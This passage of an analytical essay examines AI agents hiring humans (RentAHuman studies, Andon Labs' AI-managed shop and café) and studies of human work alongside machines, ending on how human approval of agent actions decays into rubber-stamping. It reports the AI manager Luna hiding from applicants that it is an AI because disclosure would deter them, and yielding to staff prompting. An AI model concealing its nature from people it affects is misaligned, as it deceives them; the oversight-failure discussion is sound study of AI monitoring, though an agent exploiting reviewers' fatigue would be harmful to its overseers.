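The last two are programmatic channels, meaning that software sent the listing, and together they account for 99 listings, or 32.7%. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automated posting, since a program can also operate a web browser. But the share of listings in which an agent decided to hire someone could be well below a third, because a person can write an advertisement and send it through the API, or tell an AI model exactly what to post.

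Some of the posting was clearly automated. One account, which used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times, posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. A system called GroundAssist came closest to what Bhatt calls a human API. It posted seven listings for people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send back the result in a set form. Some of its listings gave a return address that refers to whatever computer is using it. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign of automation, which seems right, but a worker who used such an address would have sent the answer to their own computer.

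Other listings read more like jokes. An account named Clawdia posted a request for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and got 31 applications. A third offered $10 for a GPS-tagged photograph of a glacier. An agent may have come up with any of these, but a person could also have thought of them as a joke and had an agent write the listings.

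Workers had no good way to tell. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 listings from the programmatic channels.

Mehta and Deshkumar also sorted suspicious listings into six classes of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting past login checks, and referral fraud. In their summary, they write that all six are for sale at a median of $25 per worker, but that is the median for the whole site. The medians for the individual classes range from $1, for social media manipulation, to $60.

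It's hard to say how much abuse there was. The six classes add up to 35 listings, but Mehta and Deshkumar report that seven simple screening rules caught 51 abusive ones. The reconnaissance class includes the calls to the library and the soft drink in Barcelona, which could both be innocent, and a more worrying request to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. The screening rules raised only one false alarm, but Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the same 303 listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new listings.

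### Many applicants and little work

One listing can offer places to many workers, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. The site's homepage advertised "12,049 total bounties" on the same day, so it probably counted each place as a bounty. A single request for 500 people to follow a social media account would then count as 500 bounties.

Very few of the places were filled, but the paper's figures for how many are inconsistent. The text reports 295, or 2.4% of the total, while the table reports a fill rate of 0.8%, which would be about 96. The text also divides 295 by the 303 listings to conclude that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled, which can't be right because more than half were still open. The number of applications is either 50,953 or 29,953. Depending on which figures are correct, there were between about 100 and 530 applications for every place filled.

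Even if 295 different people got those places, they made up only about one in 1,800 of the registered workers. The true share who found work may be higher, because the study covers only public listings and requesters can also book people directly. Mechanical Turk also had far more sign-ups than active workers, but its workers had drifted away, while those on RentAHuman were waiting for jobs. The median listing drew 29 applications, so a requester who needed one person could still fill the place if 28 applicants dropped out.

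Some people may have worked without pay. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed nobody filling the position. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters collect the work at the application stage and then disappear. One of them followed an Instagram page as a listing required, sent a screenshot as proof, and was neither accepted nor paid. This was a single attempt, and other requesters may have closed a listing because they no longer needed anyone, or because they had paid someone outside the site. In 18 of the listings, requesters suggested paying, or at least arranging payment, off the site.

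Automated posting also seems to have been partly due to enthusiasm in the launch week. The first five days accounted for 57.1% of all listings, and programmatic channels were unusually busy during the first three. From February 10, programmatic channels accounted for 24.3% of listings.

### What the listings asked for in May

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the market again on May 31. Searches found 980 listings on RentAHuman and one on Human Pages, a smaller rival. A third site had no jobs. About a fifth of the 981 listings weren't tasks, because they promoted something, offered a service or didn't ask anyone to do anything. Of the remaining 779, 404 had already been cancelled.

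YeckehZaare studied what workers would have to do or reveal to prove they had finished a job. Two people read every listing, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 779 listings, 48.5% required action in the physical world, 37.1% required a photograph and 30.9% required proof of identity. A quarter required workers to use their own accounts. The advertised price does not reflect these requirements, and a worker may have to go out to photograph the result of a task that could be done at home.

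In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 91.7% of listings allowed remote work, so physical tasks may have become more common after February. But Mehta and Deshkumar relied on the setting each poster chose, while YeckehZaare's coders read the whole text of each listing. The change in method could account for much of the difference between their results.

By May, the site was labelling some requesters as agents or bots. YeckehZaare compared the 72 listings from these requesters with 676 from requesters labelled as human, and left out 31 with unclear labels.

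| Requirement | Agent or bot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of a payment or balance | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |

The first row is consistent with agents mainly hiring people to act and observe where software can't. But the 72 agent listings came from only 20 display names, and 36 of them were under one name. Without that name, the share of agent listings with repeated checks falls from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the human share. The same name also appeared on 13 listings labelled as human, so the label doesn't reliably separate agents from people.

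Research fieldwork made up 30 of the 72 agent listings. YeckehZaare counted listings that required at least one of physical action, proof of location, or repeated checks. These made up 75.0% of the agent group and 55.3% of the comparison group. Outside fieldwork, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. YeckehZaare chose the three requirements after seeing the data and rightly calls the result a hypothesis.

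Both studies suggest that people post most of the listings on a site built for agents. Two thirds of listings came through the website in February, and 87% had the human label in May. Apart from the one Instagram test, neither study followed jobs to completion. Nobody has measured how often a worker sends back a usable photograph, or whether the agent then uses it.

### From vending machines to a shop

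Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by giving them small businesses to run. It began with vending machines in the offices of AI companies. By August 2025 it had seven, which had taken more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, the suppliers and the prices. If an agent asked, Andon Labs' staff would place orders or restock a machine for a fee. The agents were therefore already buying human labour, though only from the people running the experiment.

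The company then decided that vending machines had become "too easy" for the models (quoted in Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*). It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and commissioned a mural, and that it watches the shop through security cameras.

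The first people Luna hired were painters. According to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted by Blockworks, Luna found them on Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave instructions by phone, paid them after the job and left a review. Software followed nearly the same steps with crowd workers. The painters easily meet the conditions for being components, because they had a defined job, another firm could have done it, and they didn't need to know what the shop was for.

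Andon Market opened in April 2026. A New York Times reporter found empty front windows, no signs or price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles (reprinted in The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). The attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

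### Hiring the staff

Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and made offers. RetailWire reported that the Google Meet interviews lasted five to 15 minutes and that about half of the applicants got an offer. It also reported that Luna did most of the talking, which the founders explained by saying that AIs are "absolutely terrible at being concise".

The job advertisement didn't mention that the manager, Luna, was an AI. RetailWire reports that Luna told applicants only if they asked. Its stated reason was that the information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". If people should be told whatever would change their decision, the deterrent effect Luna cited is a strong reason to disclose it.

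Andon Labs legally employs the people Luna chose and guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote in its launch post, and then added "For now", according to Fortune (2026). An agent can select a worker but can't be a party to an employment contract, so somebody with legal standing had to take responsibility for every offer.

Luna then failed to schedule anyone for opening day, RetailWire reports. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes more scheduling problems and large, unnecessary orders within two weeks. In April, a headline on SFist, a local news site, said that Luna was paying female employees less. With only two or three employees, a pay gap could reflect bias or just differences in experience or negotiation.

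Outsiders have had trouble finding out how much Luna does alone. After a Hacker News user asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, Andon Market published a reply in Luna's voice, *On Running a Real Business*. According to the reply, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly "without human input", such as approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna asks "the Board". Full logs would be much better evidence, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong, and Luna later lost track of a handbook it had written.

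### How much money the shop has lost

KTVU reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The founders were right, as the shop had made sales but no profit by mid-August, according to Stan.

The account fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter that draws on TIME's reporting. At that rate, about $7,760 a month, the original $100,000 would last about 13 months of the three-year lease.

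The shop was still open in December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed a tablet on the counter displaying $26,247.21. That could be the remaining balance, which would mean the shop had been losing about $10,000 a month since August, or total sales since April, which would mean it was taking in about $3,300 a month.

A loss doesn't prove that an AI manages badly, since many new shops lose money under human managers and Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Publicity also makes the figures harder to interpret, because some customers come to see the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. If that is right, the shop may be worth the money to Andon Labs even though Luna is failing at the one goal it was given.

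### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, managed by an AI agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the staff and orders supplies, while baristas make the drinks and serve customers (Euronews, 2026). When hiring, it posted job listings, screened CVs, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune.

The café started with about $21,000, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*. In its first weeks it sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of the budget was left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Some of the $16,000 or more it had used up presumably went on equipment and other opening costs, so the early losses are a poor guide to how the café would do over a year.

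Andon Labs' own post about the café, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), is more informative. Andon Labs writes that in the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to deal with fresh ones going bad. The staff eventually displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

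A barista acts as a component of the café when making a latte to order, but not when warning the manager that eggs explode, which takes knowledge of the kitchen and of what the eggs are for. Mona could replace the barista in either case with another trained person, but if it hired people who only followed orders, mistakes would reach the customers. The passer-by who photographed a shop for the courier company had no way to report a problem, because the task form had room only for one picture.

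The mistakes also suggest that an agent can recruit people competently and still direct them badly. Recruiting is done in language, through advertisements, CVs and phone calls, but running a kitchen also depends on physical facts that the staff take for granted and may never think to write down.

### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna had fired an employee. According to Pirate Wires, the company said this was, as far as it knew, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Pirate Wires reporters visited the shop, and another employee told them the firing had happened. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), in TIME, presented the firing as an early glimpse of life with an AI boss.

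Several reports, mostly based on Andon Labs' account, give the steps in more detail:

1. Luna wrote a handbook six days before hiring the worker. It called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and for dismissal if the lateness continued.
2. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recorded six of these and let the other 11 pass.
3. Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
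4. Luna recommended a formal warning.
5. The staff told Luna that it had already given warnings, and prompted it again.
6. Luna recommended dismissal.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports the first two steps in a summary of an article in The Decoder. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes the change from a warning to dismissal, and Stan describes the request to search for the rules and the final review. Barmann gives Luna a larger role at the end, writing that it followed the proper termination process and informed the worker. Both versions could be true if Luna delivered the news and Andon Labs ended the contract. Whether such a review would satisfy the law on automated dismissal is a separate question.

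Luna's own rule required a formal warning at the third late arrival, which someone late for 17 of 23 shifts will typically reach by about the fourth shift. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, according to Stan, but took no action on the contract. It apparently then lost track of the warnings too, since the staff had to remind it of them. According to LobsterBlog, Luna answered late arrivals with "no worries" all 27 times, a figure that seems to include other employees.

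The lateness mattered because the shop had only three employees and some shifts had only one, so the shop stayed closed when that person was late. On one such shift the worker arrived 68 minutes late, TechFeed reports. The worker also asked to buy snacks with the company card, and bought them even though Luna had agreed and then withdrawn permission. Luna had fewer ways to intervene than a human manager on site would have had. When the worker was about to leave the shop unattended on another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP", according to Barmann.

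Luna hastily recommended a replacement who, Barmann reports, was possibly underqualified and had already missed one interview.

### Whether Luna made the decision

Stan reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the case didn't show an AI would be more ruthless. Petersson was more pessimistic about where the models are heading. Barmann quotes him telling Inc. magazine that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live with the result.

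But Luna's leniency is weak evidence of kindness, because an agent that doesn't remember its rules will look lenient whatever its attitude to lateness. Once Luna had the rule and the record in front of it, it moved from a warning to dismissal within a short exchange.

The exchange isn't good evidence of ruthlessness either. The staff hinted at an answer by pointing to a rule the worker had broken many times and then asking whether the worker was "still a good fit". Luna gave a milder recommendation, the staff prompted it again, and it agreed to the harsher one. Language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, so Luna might have kept the worker if the staff had seemed to favor that. Barmann also wrote that the agent seemed "led to this decision" by the humans who had started the project. Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge", according to Pirate Wires.

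Andon Labs could fairly easily test whether its staff determine the model's recommendation. It could give the model the same handbook and attendance record a hundred times, with a neutral question, and count how often it recommends dismissal. It could then repeat the test with staff who push for a warning, and with staff who push for dismissal. If the recommendation followed the staff each time, the decision would be a human one attributed to an AI. A single real dismissal can't settle this, however carefully people document it.

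The answer matters more because the company wants to build "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". *Andon Labs*, its Y Combinator profile, uses that phrase and calls the safety that comes from such humans "a mirage". Yet in the one dismissal the company has reported, people noticed the problem, found the rule, supplied the missing history, questioned the first recommendation and approved the second. Without them, the worker would probably have kept the job longer and the shop would have kept opening late.

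Less has been reported about the rest of the staff. Other workers called working under an AI agent "nauseating and disgusting", according to the Hebrew report in ynet's *לראשונה* (2026). Some people stayed, though, including the part-time employee who spoke to Pirate Wires and had been there since the opening. Guaranteed pay probably made staying easier than it would be under an AI manager whose decisions nobody reviewed. Neither business has published a survey of its staff, and both have too few employees for a survey to represent workers in general.

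Andon Labs has clearly changed the model behind Luna at least once while keeping the name and the job. In August, Stan reported that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed reported that it was Claude Opus 4.8. One of them may be mistaken, but the tablet KQED photographed for its December report showed a third model, Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model may remember its handbook better or be less lenient, so the August evidence may not reflect how Luna manages its current workers.

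## What studies of people and machines at work say about the component picture

The three conditions for being a component don't specify how much a person has to add to make the job come out right. The baristas in Stockholm were hired to make coffee, but they also kept some of their AI manager's mistakes from reaching customers. Researchers have studied differences in how much people add since the 1950s, mostly in places without AI, including the bridge of a warship, several coal mines and a room with a photocopier.

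### Fitts's list

The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan for air traffic control that ten psychologists wrote under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. The plan described people as better than the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, storing information for years, recalling the right piece of it, and reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. It described machines as faster, more powerful, and better at routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once.

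Experiments supported some of these entries. In one, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air and then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls, and an autopilot would have reacted much faster. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were little more than informed opinion.

Engineers who take the list literally assign each function to whichever does it better, a person or a machine, and so treat the person as a component they select. But that comparison goes out of date as machines improve. Fitts and colleagues rightly warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. One of their examples of human perception was recognising your own car in any light and from any angle, which software can now do.

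The list also fits the component picture less well than it seems to. One of the human strengths on it is improvising, which is close to the opposite of returning a set output. Fitts and colleagues valued people largely because a good operator can adapt when equipment fails or an unexpected problem comes up. They also doubted that people could watch an automatic machine for hours and then take over in an emergency, and suggested having machines monitor people instead. The foreword relays a reviewer's advice that the new field "must guard against exclusive use of the 'machine' model" of human behaviour. Another early reader, F. V. Taylor of the Naval Research Laboratory, was recommending three years later that the operator act as a simple amplifier.

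### How a ship's crew finds its position

The component picture looks strongest in ship navigation. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who worked for the US Navy in the 1980s, sailed with several navigation teams and recorded what they did. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the whole team, with its charts and instruments, as one computing system.

In open water one sailor can do the navigation alone. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, a team of up to ten takes over and fixes the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle on a ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, in San Diego harbour:

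1. A sailor on the bridge announces the moment over the intercom.
2. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, aim a telescopic sight at three landmarks and read each one's bearing, its direction in degrees, off a scale.
3. They report the numbers to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark, using a tool like a protractor to set the angle.
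5. Another sailor measures the depth of the water.
6. The navigator and an assistant interpret the results and tell the helmsman where to steer.

If a lighthouse has a bearing of 057°, the ship is somewhere on one line through the lighthouse. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Suppose the ship is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) from the lighthouse and the observer reads 057 but says 075. The line on the chart turns by 18° and misses the ship by 1,852 × sin 18°, or about 570 metres. The two lines would still cross neatly, but in the wrong place. A third line lets the plotter see that something is wrong, because the three lines form a big triangle instead of a tiny one.

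The observer meets all three conditions for being a component. The input is a landmark and a moment, the output is three digits, and the observer doesn't have to think about where the ship is. Keller and Bazerman point out that no one on the team is aware of everything going on at any moment, even though the senior members understand the whole process.

The system works well despite human weakness. Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught and corrected virtually all of them. The teams could also absorb a steady stream of new sailors.

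Overlapping knowledge explains much of this. A new sailor starts by reading bearings and later moves up to recording and plotting, which is the same order in which the numbers pass through the team. Whoever receives a number has therefore usually done the job that produced it and knows how that job goes wrong. The sailors also overhear one another, and Seifert and Hutchins noticed that they took responsibility for any work they could help with, including other people's.

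The description of the observer's slot includes none of that. Some observers did behave like pure components, or "meter readers", as Seifert and Hutchins call them. They let through errors that they would have caught by asking whether the landmark could possibly be in that direction. Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing the full compass circle on the instrument to encourage observers to think in directions. A crowdsourcing platform that hides the purpose of a task makes every worker a meter reader, so the requester has to pay extra people to catch the mistakes.

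The *Palau*'s crew also lost the use of the gyrocompass, which had let observers read true directions directly, when it broke down as the ship was entering harbour. For each bearing, they now had to add four numbers: the landmark's angle from the bow, the heading on the magnetic compass, and corrections for the ship's own magnetism and for the difference between magnetic and true north. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, found that after a rather chaotic search the team settled into a stable new way of dividing the arithmetic. Nobody had planned the whole arrangement, and much of it arose as each person adjusted to what the next person seemed to need.

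Hutchins concludes that the team found the solution before any of its members knew what it was. This supports the idea that a system of people and instruments can compute things that no one in it works out alone. But if the members had stuck to their old inputs and outputs, the team would have gone on plotting useless numbers. Hutchins writes that the people on the bridge are computational elements who "cannot be described entirely in computational terms".

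### What happened when coal miners got one task each

The navigation team's overlapping knowledge seems to have been a lucky by-product of how the Navy trains people. British coal mining shows what can happen when a new system removes this kind of overlap.

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners did the whole job of getting coal. The longwall method put dozens of men along a much longer face and gave each one task on one shift, with supervisors to coordinate them. In 1951 Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how this had broken up the old groups and harmed output and morale. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that absence in the industry averaged 20% at the time and that productivity was not keeping up with mechanisation.

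Trist and Bamforth had also visited a seam in South Yorkshire where the men had gone back to running their own groups, with high output and few accidents. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the paper. According to Trist, the board's members feared losing control at a time when they were tightening it.

Later measurements came from another coalfield, where Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two coal faces with the same cutting technology and similar geology in *Alternative Work Organizations*. On one face, the men worked in 14 separately paid groups, each with a single main task. On the other, they worked as one team with shared pay and rotated among tasks and shifts as they saw fit.

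| | Separate groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Working time spent outside the main cycle | 32% | 0.5% or less |
| Shifts missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

On the divided face, each group worked in a way that made trouble for the next. The cuttermen's pay depended on the yards they cut, so they didn't mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The men who moved the equipment forward left old roof supports lying where the cuttermen would work. A quarter of working time went on extra jobs that one group had created for another. Few people complained, because the mine paid for the extra jobs too.

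The divided face could also never get ahead of schedule, because a group that finished early had to stop and leave the next task to somebody else. The single team carried on and was ahead of schedule in 22% of cycles.

This comparison covered only two faces, and Trist and colleagues expected the best divided faces to beat the worst undivided ones. The single team also had a shared bonus as well as varied work, so pay could explain some of the difference. Another comparison in the same study helps separate the effects of pay and varied work. It covered two teams with the same shared pay and the same freedom to pick up the next task. One team mostly kept each man to one job and one place, while the other moved its men around. The team that moved its men around got 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When conditions got worse, its absence rate stayed the same and the other team's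 went up.

That gap is consistent but small compared with the 17 points between the original two faces. The two measures aren't identical, but most of the 17 points probably came from shared pay and joint responsibility, and fairly little from variety itself. If so, giving people one narrow task does only limited harm as long as they have a reason to care what happens after it and the authority to act on it, both of which the men on the divided face lacked.

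Trist also distinguishes two kinds of spare capacity: redundancy of parts, where a system has extra people who can each do one thing, and redundancy of functions, where each person can do several. Suppose a job consists of four tasks and every worker is absent on 10% of days, independently of the others. Five workers who can all do every task cover the job on 92% of days. If each knows only one task, the fifth worker can back up only one of the other four, and they cover the job on 72% of days. It takes eight single-task workers, two for each task, to do better than the five who can do everything.

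A coal mine pays its men every day, so avoiding three extra wages is a strong reason to employ all-rounders. An online marketplace pays nothing to people who are waiting, so it can afford to rely on redundancy of parts. This is one reason the component design suits a crowdsourcing platform much better than it suited a mine.

The miners' groups lasted longer than the coal board's attitude might suggest. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that the groups survived new machinery and changes to the pay system. They lost their independence when full automation arrived, along with surveillance systems that let managers see what everyone was doing.

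### What instructions leave out

A requester who wants to use people as components has to put everything those people need into the instructions. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, showed why instructions can't include everything. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed first-time users of a large photocopier. A computer in the copier inferred their likely goal and displayed instructions one step at a time. The users worked in pairs, so their conversation revealed how they understood each step.

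The copier could detect an opened cover or a pressed button, but it had no access to the conversation. Some of the trouble came from repeated instructions, which could mean either "now do the same for the next page" or "that didn't work, try again". The users had to decide which. When they guessed wrong, the copier often couldn't detect the mistake and continued with instructions for a situation they weren't in.

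Suchman concluded that people use a plan or an instruction as one resource among others when they decide what to do. Longer instructions help only up to a point, since somebody has to interpret the additions as well. The courier company's agent doesn't tell the passer-by what to do if a bus is parked in front of the shop. She waits for the bus to leave so that she can photograph the shop, and doesn't think of the waiting as part of the job.

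Suchman watched a few beginners struggle with a 1980s machine. A current AI agent could look through the passer-by's camera and answer questions about the bus, which would fix many of the problems she recorded. But somebody still has to notice anything unexpected, such as an owner clearing out the shop, and point the camera at it.

### Why automation doesn't just take over a share of the work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in aviation and other risky industries, criticized lists like Fitts's in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that such lists rest on the assumption of substitution, meaning that a machine can take over one function while the rest of the work stays the same. A new machine, they argued, changes the work of everyone around it, because people have to set it up, give it data, monitor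 it and deal with the results. Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that the tasks left for people are often the hardest.

A taxi driver recognises a school bus and stops without help. When Waymo automated the driving, it also created a new job, in which someone in an office in another state answers a car's query about a bus. No taxi driver ever had that job, so it can't have been on a list of things that people do better than machines.

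Dekker and Woods argued from earlier research and ran no experiment of their own. They wanted designers to stop asking who should do what and to ask how people and machines could work well together. That is sensible advice, but a designer with a limited budget still has to choose what to automate. A list of strengths remains a reasonable place to start, as long as the designer doesn't treat the choice as final once the machine is running.

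### Heteromation and ghost work

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, two scholars of computing and society, offer an economic explanation for why a company would design jobs for components when people contribute so much more, a question the studies of ships, mines and copiers don't answer. In a 2014 article and the book *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017), they use the word heteromation for arrangements that draw economic value from cheap or free human work in computer networks. The people in these arrangements are indispensable, but they earn little and hardly anyone notices them. Examples include Mechanical Turk and the online game *League of Legends*, whose players judged complaints about other players' behaviour, which saved the company from paying staff to do it.

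Heteromation explains why a role can be defined narrowly even when the person in it contributes more. The company pays only for the defined output and gets everything else for free. But heteromation is a very broad moral category. It covers someone who labels images for a cent each because the rent is due, and someone who enjoys judging disputes in a game. Both create value for a company, but it's much less clear that the player has grounds for complaint.

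For *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, both at Microsoft Research, interviewed and surveyed workers on four platforms in the United States and India, including Mechanical Turk. They describe a "paradox of automation's last mile" in which, once software learns to do one task, its developers move on to something harder and need people for that, so there is always some human work left.

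Events since 2019 partly support this, as AI companies have been hiring lawyers and marketing writers while simple labelling work declines. But the new tasks mostly go to new people. Someone who used to label photographs can't simply switch to legal work, so the paradox is little comfort to people whose tasks have just disappeared. The pattern has held so far, but it may not hold for every future task.

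Gray and Suri also found that the workers were far less isolated than the platforms made them look. Workers warned one another about requesters who didn't pay, passed on good tasks and explained confusing instructions. In a related 2016 study that Gray and Suri conducted with Ming Yin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, more than 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers reported whom they communicated with. Their answers revealed a substantial network, which some workers had formed themselves in a marketplace Amazon had built for interchangeable strangers.

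A system's design may treat people as components even though its success depends on them doing more than a component would. The design correctly describes what the company pays for and whom it can replace, but it leaves out the noticing, interpreting and fixing that people do to deliver what their role requires.

How much the component picture leaves out depends on the task. It is close to complete for tasks like reCAPTCHA, which worked well even though its users contributed almost nothing beyond the words they typed. It becomes less accurate when the instructions have gaps, when one person's output affects the next person's work, or when conditions change partway through.

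### Repairing what AI produces

Somebody has to check the text and code that AI models now write and fix the mistakes. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of them, including some who didn't use chatbots. Teachers, for example, had started checking whether students had written their own homework. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so both numbers may have changed a lot.

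Repair work can be hard to see even for the person doing it. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. It gave them 246 real tasks on software they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. With AI they took 19% longer, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent some of the extra time reviewing and cleaning up its code. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but programmers may well still misjudge how AI affects the time they take.

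Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees for their 2026 field study, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. Product managers and designers there had begun to write code with AI. Engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' half-finished work, often because somebody had asked for a quick favour in a chat message or at their desk.

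The study covered a single company and doesn't quantify the engineers' extra hours. But the favours resemble the extra jobs at the divided coal face, except that the mine paid for those jobs and so had a record of them. A company that credits the finished code to the designer and the AI has no record of the favours, so its engineers will look easier to replace than they are.

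## Why a person in the loop may not be in control

Suppose a courier company wants its dispatcher to approve every route plan before a van leaves. The plans arrive forty at a time, each with "approve" and "reject" buttons, and after a week the dispatcher clicks "approve" on all of them.

The dispatcher who approves the agent's plans is now a component of the system. The plans come in a set form, the agent can act on an approval whether or not anybody has read the plan, and anyone else in the office could give that approval. Code that always returned "approve" would do the same job. The dispatcher still has the title and the stop button, so the best way to notice the change is to slip in a bad plan and see whether the dispatcher rejects it.

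### How often people approve what an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Many have stopped looking at them. About 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

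The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The controlled experiment is much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

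Anthropic also ran the same commands through a classifier, a program that checks each action automatically, and it blocked 937 of them. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. They were therefore least useful on the commands that needed a second check. Adding a person behind this classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

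The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default for most subscribers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everything else, the classifier decides, and the user gets the prompts back if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. That is close to what Bhatt meant by people going from "in the loop" to "on call".

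### Why false alarms push a reviewer towards "approve"

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer catches 60% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | about 200 | about 206 |
| Approved | 4 | about 9,790 | about 9,794 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 97% of the stops are false alarms, so for every harmful request the reviewer catches, about 33 colleagues tell the reviewer that their request was fine and that they are now late. The four harmful requests that got through may not come to light for months. Nearly all the feedback the reviewer gets is therefore a reason to approve more requests.

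The usual way of scoring people makes this worse. The reviewer is right 98% of the time, while somebody who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time and works much faster.

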